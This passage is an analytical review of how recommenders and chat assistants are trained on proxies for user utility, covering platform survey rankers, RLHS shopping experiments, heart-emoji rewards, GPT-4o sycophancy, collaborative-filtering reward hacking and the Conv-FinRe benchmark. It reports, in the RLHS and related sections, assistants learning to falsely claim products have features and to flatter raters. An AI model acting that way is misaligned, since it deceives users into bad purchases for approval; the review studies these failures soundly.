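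Bakhshi and colleagues then checked whether survey answers helped predict if a user would return the next day. A model based on behaviour alone was right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers to the return question raised this to 83.0%, while neither of the other questions made a significant difference. They used predicted answers to the return question to adjust each video's ranking score. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, loses points in proportion to the shortfall if it is below 0.38, and otherwise keeps its score. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

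The drops in complaints suggest that the rule removed some videos people disliked. Choosing the question for its ability to predict return is harder to justify as a way of measuring utility. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a 14-day test don't establish longer-term value to users. By their criterion, a company would discard "worth your time" for failing to predict how often people use its product, even though a separate measure of utility should be able to diverge from usage.

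All these platform tests also report gains in engagement, retention or both, where they measured them. They don't establish that satisfaction and engagement usually rise together, because companies may launch and publish only the rankers that raise both. Suppose a company tries 100 survey-trained rankers, all of which make users more satisfied, but half of which raise engagement and half of which lower it. If it launches and writes about only the 50 that raise engagement, every published case will show both measures rising. Meta says that all the uses of UTIS it deployed improved retention, as we would expect if Meta considers retention when deciding what to deploy. Khambatta and colleagues, who had no product to protect, found that their ideal-preference recommendations made people feel better off but attracted fewer readers. Companies do sometimes accept a loss on one measure, as YouTube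 did when its switch to watch time lowered its views, though in that case it did so for the sake of another measure of engagement.

A company could test whether a survey answer has become another poor proxy by training the ranker on one question and evaluating it with a different one. Meta, for example, could rank videos by predicted interest, then ask users in both the treatment and control groups whether the videos were worth their time, ideally both immediately and some days later. If interest ratings rose but the worth-your-time answers stayed flat, the ranker would have improved the measure it was trained on without making people feel their time was better spent. Publishing the experiments that lowered engagement would show how often engagement and survey answers conflict.

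### Letting people state their interests

Platforms also let users say what they want to see more or less of. In 2023, Facebook introduced "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons that temporarily raised or lowered the ranking score of a reel and others like it (Meta, *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels*, 2023). Meta launched a newer tool, "Your Algorithm", for Instagram Reels in December 2025, extended it to the rest of Instagram's recommendations in June 2026, and brought it to Facebook in October (Sunil, *Meta launches 'Your Algorithm' on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, 2026). Facebook users can add or remove topics or write what they want in plain language, and Facebook may ask a follow-up question when they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026).

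People seem to know things about their tastes that a recommender misses. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study on the film site MovieLens, a person's guess about a film predicted their later rating better than all the machine signals combined. Adding the guess to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. Among the hundred films the system ranked highest for someone, its predictions hardly distinguished the ones they would like from the rest. This supports asking people about particular items. Summaries of earlier guesses could not replace a guess about the film in question, and a list of preferred topics is even less specific. However, most people ignored the prompts to guess.

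A user's written instruction may affect recommendations less than it appears to. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, notes that Meta combines instructions with its existing signals, and that TikTok's topic controls reduce a subject without eliminating it. In his example, someone spends two weeks reading about a friend's suspected illness. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed may keep showing articles about the disease. If the reader asks for less of it and later opens one related article, a system that treats the request as just another signal may start recommending the subject again.

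Trattner argues that an explicit removal or pause of a topic should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" can remain adaptive. He proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline. These tests would establish whether the controls work as described, but not whether they make users better off. They also would not cover people who never open the settings and so still get the default ranking.

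## Training experiments: an assistant rewarded by ratings given before the outcome

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy, and rates the conversation as soon as it ends, gives that rating before seeing the television, whereas a viewer who answers Meta's or Kuaishou's survey has had a chance to see the video. The chatbot's rating reflects how good the advice sounded, so an assistant trained on such feedback may learn to sound good rather than to be right. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* by training chatbots on immediate feedback and scoring the customers' purchases separately.

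### A shop where only the chatbot knows the products

Each conversation takes place in a simulated shop that sells three products of one type, such as televisions. Every product has a price and eight features, each listed as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all this information, but the customer sees at most the prices. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the cheapest product that meets it. Two similar settings replace the products with restaurants, where a feature might be fresh pasta, and online courses, where it might be a certificate.

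The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small language models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who consulted two shops' chatbots and judged which service was more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each setting and used two algorithms to train assistants on them. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reward model is trained to predict the comparisons. The assistant then generates new answers, and training makes those that the reward model scores highly more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Kuaishou adapted for its video ranker, trains the assistant on the stored comparisons without a reward model. The researchers tested the trained assistants on 1,200 new scenarios, in which the simulated customer also gave a rating from 1 to 5.

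### Scoring the purchase

Utility in this study is a score for what the customer bought, whatever the customer thought of the service. Buying nothing scores 0. A product that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. For a customer who needs 8K resolution, three televisions might score as follows:

| Purchase | Utility |
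|---|---:|
| 8K television at $1,200 | 1,200/1,200 = 1 |
| 8K television at $1,500 | 1,200/1,500 = 0.8 |
| Television without 8K at $900 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 |

If the chatbot falsely claims that the $900 television has 8K, that television looks like the best buy, and a customer who believes the claim ends up with a utility of −1 when 1 was available.

### Ratings rose while utility fell

With immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell well below zero. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings rescaled to a range of −1 to 1. "Hindsight" is the remedy Liang and colleagues propose, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

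| Algorithm | Feedback used in training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. For utility to average −0.71, between 71% and 86% of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. The penalty of −1 for such a purchase is arbitrary, but it does not affect which of the two PPO assistants scores higher. Suitable purchases can have added at most 0.15 to the average of the assistant trained on immediate feedback, so even with no penalty it would score below the other assistant's 0.18.

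Utility fell significantly further under PPO than under DPO. This fits the usual pattern of reward hacking, since PPO lets the assistant try new answers and so find more ways to raise its reward. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate feedback again raised Llama-3-8B's ratings and lowered its utility.

The assistants trained on immediate feedback had learned to make false claims. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. Two of the three models could, at $1,807 and $1,475, but the table did not specify whether the third, at $953, could. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that all three could and pointed to the $953 model, which the customer bought. The hindsight-trained assistant said that the table did not specify whether the $953 model could play 3D films, and recommended the one at $1,475.

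A follow-up by an overlapping team, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how often this happens. They took the cheapest product in each scenario, varied whether it had the feature the customer wanted, and recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed that it did:

| Feature in the chatbot's table | Claimed present, before training | Claimed present, after training |
|---|---:|---:|
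| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. Therefore, about 73% of the assistant's positive claims were correct according to the table before training, and only 39% afterwards. A customer who simply assumed that the cheapest product had the feature would have been right in 33% of cases, so a "yes" from the trained assistant added very little information. The researchers also estimated what the model took to be true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between those estimates and the model's claims, and had less effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

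### A forecast that the assistant can change

Liang and colleagues attribute the result to the timing of the ratings. The value of the advice depends on how the purchase turns out, so a customer who rates it immediately has to predict the outcome, and that prediction depends partly on what the assistant has just claimed.

In an invented example, only one television might suit a customer, the table doesn't give its resolution, and 30% of such televisions turn out to have 8K. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer buys nothing. If it claims that the television has 8K, the customer is 95% sure that it does and buys it.

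| Assistant's answer | Utility the customer expects | Average utility after delivery |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Not specified" | 0 | 0 |
| "It has 8K" | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |

Training on the customer's expectation rewards the false claim, and training on the outcome penalises it. Liang and colleagues call the two quantities the foresight value and the hindsight value. Both are expected utilities, and in both the customer acts on what the assistant claimed. They differ in whose beliefs about the product the expectation uses:

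foresight value = E[U], with the facts drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], with the facts drawn from a model of the world that has not seen the conversation

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people buy unsuitable products for training would be unethical in some settings. The remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), therefore uses a language model to simulate what happens after the purchase, and the rater gives feedback only after seeing the simulated outcome.

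The simulation can be somewhat inaccurate and still discourage the false claim. If the simulator put the chance of 8K at 45% in the example, the false claim would score −0.10, which is still worse than honesty. The assistant can't raise that score by being more persuasive, because the simulator isn't given the assistant's claim. But a simulator that put the chance at 60% would give the false claim a score of +0.20, which could teach the assistant to mislead.

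A weaker simulator was good enough in the experiments. Average utility was 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own PPO training, and 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model simulated them.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater must see. If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step and the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the part that remains hidden can change the comparison between two assistants by at most

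γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one step. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A television's resolution is obvious on the first day, but a course that is supposed to lead to a better job would need a much longer simulation. The theorem assumes that raters judge the outcomes they see correctly apart from random error, and it does not prove that immediate ratings must produce false claims. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

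Ratings given in hindsight also depend on what the rater has learned by then. The hindsight results above come from a version called partial hindsight, in which the rater learns about the purchased product but not about the alternatives. In one failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one at $950 and another at $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant described the $950 one as the only suitable machine. The customer bought it, for a utility of 0.81. A buyer who never hears of the $770 machine has no reason to complain, so the feedback does little to discourage this kind of omission.

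### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or about prices, and read answers that the assistant had generated in advance. They decided what to buy, if anything, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

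| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they found out what they had bought. Their early ratings correlated with utility for the hindsight-trained assistant but not significantly for the other, so a company that collected only early ratings could not have told that one assistant was much worse.

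In the simulations, immediate feedback pushed the assistant strongly towards false claims. The early human ratings didn't penalise those claims, but they didn't clearly reward them either, since a difference of 0.05 is well within chance. Training on ratings from people like these might therefore produce false claims more slowly than training on the simulated customer did, or the result might depend more on whether other parts of the training encourage honesty.

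The significance tests assume that participants are independent, but they shared ten scenarios and read pre-generated answers, so the results are more certain for these ten conversations than for shopping advice in general. According to the paper, the hindsight-trained assistant did better consistently across the scenarios, so one or two of them are unlikely to account for the whole difference. No participant spent or lost any money.

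### Simulated raters and a narrow score

The main inference from these experiments is that immediate approval is a dangerous training signal. The weakest part of that inference is its reliance on a language model as the rater. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated customer against people in ten training scenarios, with 30 people judging each pair of shops. The model's preference matched the majority in all ten, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. A simulated rater that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match all ten in about 6% of such tests. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out the minority, who might include the more suspicious shoppers.

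The simulated customer's instructions may have added to the problem. They define a rating of 5 as clear, accurate and highly helpful information, but the customer can't check accuracy before the purchase. Real customers can look up a television's resolution in a minute, and many would, so the experiment is closer to a case where people can't easily verify the advice, such as which course will be well taught.

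Utility covers only one requirement and the price. A television that meets the 8K requirement at the lowest price scores 1 even if its other seven features are poor, and a much better one that costs 25% more scores 0.8. The three rules also don't cover how to score a product whose feature is unspecified, which might turn out to suit the customer. The score is still well suited to catching false claims about a feature that somebody needs, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two honest assistants with different ideas of good value.

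The models are old and small by the standards of late 2026. A newer assistant may start out more reluctant to invent a feature, but it may also be better at working out what pleases a rater. Its greater ability is therefore not a reason to expect a better result.

### Newer models and real approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a related experiment with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, simulated customers chose between two pitches for the same product, and training reinforced the pitch most of them preferred. Misrepresentation increased in every case, but from a low base. The largest rise for Qwen was from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, and for Llama from 2.28% to 2.60%. These rises amount to only about five and three more misleading pitches per thousand, though the relative increases are 57% and 14%. Qwen's largest rise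 came with almost no gain in sales.

The effect is in the same direction as in the shop experiment but differs in size. A plausible reason is that a sales pitch can improve through better writing, whereas an assistant asked whether a television has 8K can do little except give a disappointing true answer or make a false claim. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but nobody measured whether buyers would have been better off.

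Companies have also trained assistants on the approval of real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emojis that people attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions, with different weights, to the rewards for helpfulness and safety that they used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A live test gave each version at least a million prompts:

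| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score (offline) | Replies containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained version began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. That habit is easy to spot, but it can account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also observed. Cheerfulness may benefit someone who wants company much more than someone who needs a correct answer. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

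In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, but OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* names several other changes that may have contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of that signal. *Expanding on sycophancy* also describes OpenAI's small live tests, which look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, all of which flattery could raise.

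A second reward model can sometimes reveal the problem early. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat. For version 12, a reward model based on user conversations rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, while another based on internal conversations rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. Their final standard is still engagement, so this check can detect a model that scores well with only one reward model, but not a model that keeps people chatting without benefiting them.

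Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com, first on what people bought and then on the objections they raised in conversation. The share of test sessions in which the purchased product appeared in the agent's top ten rose from 61% to 89%. This is a large gain in predicting purchases, but the study counts a purchase as success and does not measure returns or later regret. The purchase-based stage also uses only sessions that ended in a sale, so it has no examples in which the best advice was to buy nothing.

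One of the paper's success stories shows why the later outcome matters. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day. The original reply listed sets from several brands, all marked for next-day delivery. The trained agent recommended sets from some of the same brands but described them as supporting 30-minute delivery, and a language model acting as judge marked the problem as solved. These may have been different listings, or the faster service may have been real, but the judge assessed only the agent's answer, not whether an outfit arrived that day.

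A retailer could run the missing test by using its existing records to train one agent on purchases and another on purchases that customers kept. It could then compare the two on returns, complaints and a survey a month after delivery, including customers who bought nothing. The survey would be needed because returns would not capture people who keep an unsuitable product because sending it back is too much trouble.

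## Training experiments: language models rewarded by a collaborative-filtering score

The shopping assistants learned from customers' ratings or choices. A language model that picks items from a catalogue can instead learn from another recommender's score, which takes very little compute for any user and item. That score predicts logged behaviour, which is itself a proxy for user utility.

### Two stages of training

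*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) provides an open-source version of the training process. The process first turns each item's title and description into a short sequence of codes, called a semantic identifier. Similar items tend to share their first codes. Some other systems give each item a single token of its own, called an atomic identifier.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the language model reads a user's history as a list of identifiers and learns to predict the next one. The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the language model is the policy and each item it proposes is an action. Most teams use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model proposes a group of items for one user, often 16, and each item receives a reward. Training then makes the items with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

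The simplest reward is 1 for the item the user chose next and 0 for any other. If the group doesn't contain the chosen item, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the example. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that at the start of reinforcement learning, the group contained the chosen item for only 37% of training examples on a dataset of office products and 11% on one of sports goods.

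Collaborative filtering (CF) predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of many users. Researchers train a CF model on users' histories, freeze it, and use its score for the user and each proposed item as the reward. They usually use SASRec, a small neural network that processes a user's history in order and scores every item in the catalogue.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ReRe method, compared several rewards on Amazon reviews. The collaborative reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The table gives each recommender's HR@10.

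| Recommender | Toys | Industrial supplies |
|---|---:|---:|
| SASRec, ranking the items itself | 0.058 | 0.109 |
| Language model rewarded with SASRec's scores | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| Language model rewarded for exact matches | 0.109 | 0.171 |

The language model rewarded with SASRec's scores found fewer of the hidden items than SASRec did. A weak CF model therefore can't fully explain the result, because the language model didn't learn some of the information about users that SASRec had captured. These runs probably skipped supervised fine-tuning, since another run in the same comparison has the same scores as the version of ReRe that skips it. If so, the model had to learn users' tastes from the reward alone.

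Kong and colleagues also replaced part of MiniOneRec's reward with SASRec's scores, and accuracy dropped significantly. They suspected reward hacking. The two teams share several members, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Neither team identified which part of the score the model had exploited.

### Splitting the score in two

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated that question in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They used Amazon reviews of beauty products (7,819 items and 15,750 test users) and sports goods (10,052 items and 19,679 test users). Their main language model was a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In each setting, all the reinforcement learning runs started from the same fine-tuned model.

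Besides measuring accuracy, Li and colleagues counted how many different items ranked first for at least one user. On Beauty with semantic identifiers, training on SASRec's scores cut this number from 1,317 to 837, while HR@10 barely changed (0.0851 to 0.0843). They call a fall of at least 30% "exposure collapse", and it occurred in all four combinations of dataset and identifier, with falls of between 36% and 80%. SASRec's own rankings of the Beauty catalogue put 3,407 different items first, so its scores contained plenty of variety that the language model did not pick up.

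To find the cause, they split the score of item i for user u into two parts:

score(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i).

Here m(i) is the item's average score over users' histories, which they estimated from a sample of 4,000, and ε(u, i) is the remainder specific to user u. They then trained one model on each part. The table gives the results with semantic identifiers, averaged over three runs for each reward.

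| Reward | Beauty: HR@10 | Beauty: different top items | Sports: HR@10 | Sports: different top items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 0.0473 | 840 |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 | 0.0476 | 840 |
| Exact match | 0.0876 | 1,659 | 0.0495 | 788 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0843 | 837 | 0.0418 | 169 |
| Item average only | 0.0318 | 32 | 0.0306 | 15 |
| User-specific remainder only | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 0.0433 | 699 |

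Training on the average alone gave almost every user the same few top items, while training on the remainder produced far more variety than training on the full score. The size of the effect also depended on the weight given to the average. Doubling that weight left 358 top items on Beauty.

The random and exact-match rewards test whether reinforcement learning narrows recommendations regardless of the reward. Random rewards changed the number of top items by at most 21 in any of the four settings. Exact match increased variety on Beauty and reduced it slightly on Sports. In this study, exact match also included a larger penalty for wrong items that the model ranked highly. It is a less closely matched control because its learning rate was about three times as high with semantic identifiers.

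Scores from three other CF models also reduced variety in every setting, so the result does not depend on SASRec. Training two larger language models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on SASRec's scores for Beauty raised HR@10 but reduced the number of top items by 41% and 23% respectively, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss of variety.

These experiments are strong evidence that the item average contributes to the collapse. They do not show how much of the original collapse it caused, because a model trained on one part alone may behave differently from one trained on both.

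### Why the same item wins for everyone

An invented example of the author's own shows how this can happen. Two users have different favourites among three items, and a CF model knows it:

| Item | Score for user 1 | Score for user 2 | Average | Scores minus the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 and 0 |
| A | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | +2.5 and −2.5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | −2.5 and +2.5 |

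The CF model would rank A first for user 1 and B first for user 2. A policy that can't tell the users apart gets an average reward of 5 if it always shows P, and 3.5 if it always shows A or always shows B. Training therefore pushes it towards P, which is neither user's favourite. Subtracting each item's average score removes this pressure, because all three items then give such a policy an average reward of 0.

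A real policy can partly tell users apart. Suppose it guesses the user correctly with probability q and shows that user's favourite. Its expected reward is 6q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 5q, which beats P only if q is above 0.8. Once the averages are subtracted, its expected reward is 5q − 2.5, which beats P's zero if q is above 0.5. The corrected reward therefore favours personalised recommendations even when the policy has much weaker evidence about the user.

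With the correction, the personalised recommendations at q = 0.6 have an average CF score of 4, whereas P would have scored 5. If the CF score were the users' utility, always showing P would be the right choice for a policy with so little information, and the correction would make users worse off. The case for the correction is stronger if CF scores overrate items with wide appeal, or if a policy that has settled on P stops showing A and B and so never learns who likes them.

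GRPO already subtracts the average score of the items proposed to each user, but this lowers P, A and B by the same amount, so P keeps its lead of 1.5. *Hierarchical Latent Reasoning for LLM-based Recommendation* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) standardises CF scores separately for each user, which also leaves P ahead. When Li and colleagues applied only that normalisation, with semantic identifiers, it left 699 top items on Beauty and 205 on Sports, compared with 837 and 169 for the raw score. Penalising the policy ten times as heavily for drifting from the fine-tuned model also hardly helped.

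### Correcting the reward item by item

Li and colleagues first propose per-item centring, which subtracts each item's average and is equivalent to training on the remainder alone. Much of the benefit comes from a few items. On Beauty with semantic identifiers, correcting only the 79 items with the highest averages (1% of the catalogue) closed about 30% of the gap in variety between the raw score and full centring.

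Centring still favours items whose scores vary a lot between users. In the example, the maximum reward is 2.5 for A but only 0.5 for an item with scores of 3 and 2. The second correction, per-item standardisation, also divides by the standard deviation of the item's scores, so the maximum reward for either item is 1. A minimum divisor stops tiny differences in an item's scores from producing large rewards.

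With semantic identifiers, standardisation raised the number of top items to 1,915 on Beauty and 1,652 on Sports. It also raised accuracy (HR@10) on Sports from 0.0418 with the raw score to 0.0464, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.0473. On Beauty, however, accuracy was 0.0818, significantly below the 0.0851 the model started with. With atomic identifiers, both corrections at least matched the starting accuracy. The exact-match reward was more accurate than either correction in three of the four settings, so a developer interested only in the accuracy of the first ten results would have little reason to use a CF score.

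The item average only partly reflects popularity. The number of times an item appears in the log (on a logarithmic scale) accounts for 38% of the variation in SASRec's averages on Beauty and 67% on Sports. Subtracting a popularity penalty also increased variety, but less than either correction did.

### Losses for users with less popular tastes

Overall accuracy concealed a loss for some users. Li and colleagues looked separately at people whose hidden item was of middling popularity, between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the catalogue. Their HR@10 fell in all four settings when the model trained on SASRec's raw scores:

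| Reward | Beauty, semantic | Sports, semantic | Beauty, atomic | Sports, atomic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 0.0346 | 0.0123 | 0.0396 | 0.0097 |
| SASRec's score | 0.0315 | 0.0054 | 0.0284 | 0.0051 |
| Centred score | 0.0392 | 0.0114 | 0.0373 | 0.0065 |
| Standardised score | 0.0401 | 0.0149 | 0.0388 | 0.0077 |

On Sports with semantic identifiers, these rates mean that the number of such users who found their item in the top ten fell from about 93 to 41, out of 7,563. On Beauty with atomic identifiers, the average hides much of the loss. About 74 fewer users in the middle group found their item, but about 56 more users outside that group found theirs, so the total fell by only about 17.

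Standardisation recovered most or all of these losses except on Sports with atomic identifiers, where it recovered about half. On Beauty, it lowered accuracy for users whose hidden item was popular. With semantic identifiers, their HR@10 was 0.142 with the standardised score, compared with 0.156 with the raw one. The choice of reward therefore partly determines which users the system serves well, and a single accuracy figure doesn't determine which group should take priority.

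### More variety without more benefit

The study measures variety and the recovery of hidden items, but neither shows whether users benefit. Recommending products at random, for instance, would cover the whole catalogue. In one of the study's tests, which used a different CF model on Sports, standardisation raised the number of top items from 412 to 3,079 while HR@10 fell from 0.0475 to 0.0392.

The experiments therefore show which part of a proxy the training exploited, but they do not measure how much welfare users lost from this. When everybody gets P, users who would have been happy with P lose nothing, but users with rare tastes, like the niche fans in Besbes and colleagues' model, could lose a great deal.

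### Exact matches and ranked scores

The exact-match reward avoids the pull of the item average, but it can make long candidate lists worse. Chen and colleagues tested it on five Amazon datasets, again with a penalty for wrong items. On all five, the top of the list generally improved and the list of several hundred candidates got worse. On office products, for example, NDCG@10 rose from 0.116 to 0.126, but the share of test cases with the hidden item among the first 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. This loss matters because many platforms use such models to pick candidates for a later ranking stage. One system at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao passes on 1,500 candidates.

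They trace the loss to the log, which records only one next item per user. Suppose a printer owner buys paper and the model had also proposed black ink. Training penalises the ink, even though it was a sensible proposal. This happens with many similar users, so ink ranks lower for people who were about to buy it. Adding a term that preserves the fine-tuned model's order among items outside the proposed group recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost on office products and kept the gain at the top of the list. Li and colleagues measured accuracy only within the first ten results, where this defect is least visible.

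Learned scores can also work well as rewards. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a frozen ranking model to score 32 candidates per user, then gave the top five a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They also continued some supervised training and limited how much any one penalised item could change the model. HR@10 rose from 0.068 to 0.075 on Beauty, from 0.057 to 0.079 on Toys and from 0.037 to 0.049 on Sports. The optimisation method also mattered, because with one of their two language models, ordinary GRPO on the same rewards became unstable on all three datasets and accuracy dropped sharply.

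Using ranks instead of raw scores may also have helped. In the example with P, A and B, rewarding only each user's top item gives P no reward, so its lead disappears. Rewarding the top two restores its lead, because P is in the top two for both users. But the main results are hit rates and NDCG, which measure accuracy, and accuracy can stay high while variety shrinks. Zheng and colleagues also chose the version of each model that did best on held-out validation data, which guards against training for too long on a flawed reward.

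Companies that use their production ranking models as rewards report related problems. At the retailer JD.com, Xu, Yao and Zou found in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) that such a reward helped most when the language model was unsure and the ranking model could distinguish the right item from the other proposals. In other cases it did little or made things worse. They attribute this to exposure bias in the ranking model's training logs. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) adds that a ranking model is unreliable on items unlike those it was trained on, and that a rising score therefore does not guarantee better recommendations.

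Kuaishou also considered its reward model vulnerable to reward hacking, and tried replacing it with feedback from users who had seen the model's recommendations. In one of the live comparisons in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), time spent in the app rose slightly more with user feedback (0.299%) than with the reward model (0.269%).

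## Conv-FinRe: a benchmark that scores advice against inferred utility

Most of the experiments with collaborative-filtering rewards judge a recommender by whether it finds the item the user chose next. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor test of investment advice, because short-term price movements and emotions can lead investors to make purchases that conflict with their long-term goals. If a cautious saver buys Tesla shares after a three-day rise, a benchmark that treats the purchase as the right answer rewards an adviser for recommending Tesla.

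Conv-FinRe, released in February 2026, tests language models that recommend stocks in conversation. It scores each recommendation against what the user bought and against an estimate of how well each stock suits the user's risk tolerance. Wang and colleagues call this utility grounding, although they infer the utility from the same purchases.

Wang and colleagues compare Conv-FinRe with seven earlier benchmarks, which cover films, music, video and finance. None of them scores recommendations against a utility that depends on the user, though FAR-Trans, the financial benchmark, does include signals that change over time. Wang and colleagues accept clicks and ratings as reliable proxies for utility in many consumer domains. That seems too strong, because the news readers in Lu and colleagues' study clicked more often on the articles they liked less.

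### Ten people and ten stocks

Ten participants filled in a questionnaire about their finances, investment experience and attitude to risk. They then used a simulation in which they repeatedly bought shares, watched prices move, and saw the return and volatility of their portfolio. The prices cover the 30 trading days from 6 August to 17 September 2025. The benchmark describes each stock using the seven days before a decision, which would explain why each person has 23 decision steps. This gives 230 test cases in total.

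The ten stocks come from the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed companies. Wang and colleagues chose them to differ in beta, which measures how strongly a stock tends to move with the market. A stock with a beta of 2 typically rises or falls by about 2% when the market moves by 1%. The low-risk group is Procter & Gamble, Merck and Verizon; the moderate group is Linde and Exxon Mobil; and the high-risk group is JPMorgan Chase, Amazon, 3M, Simon Property and Tesla. The betas range from 0.36 for Procter & Gamble and Verizon to 2.07 for Tesla.

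Wang and colleagues generated the benchmark's conversations from the participants' questionnaires and simulated purchases. Each conversation opens with a four-turn interview in which the user describes their goals, constraints and feelings about risk, in language that matches their financial knowledge. At each later step, three simulated advisers make recommendations, and the user states what the participant bought and gives a generated reason for it. Three experts rated the plausibility of a sample of ten dialogues at an average of 8.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

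A model under test receives the interview, the earlier steps and a description of each stock's recent performance, and must then rank all ten stocks. The conversation grows from four turns at the first step to 26 at the last. The model never receives the formula for the user's utility, but one of the three advisers bases its recommendations on that formula.

### Return minus two penalties for risk

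The utility of stock s for user i at step t is

U = return − λᵢ · variance − γᵢ · drawdown.

All three quantities describe the seven days before the decision:

- Return is the stock's mean return.
- Variance measures how widely its returns spread around that mean, and a sudden gain raises it as much as a sudden loss.
- Drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. If a share price goes from 100 to 104, then 98.8, then 103, the drawdown is 5%, although the price has risen overall.

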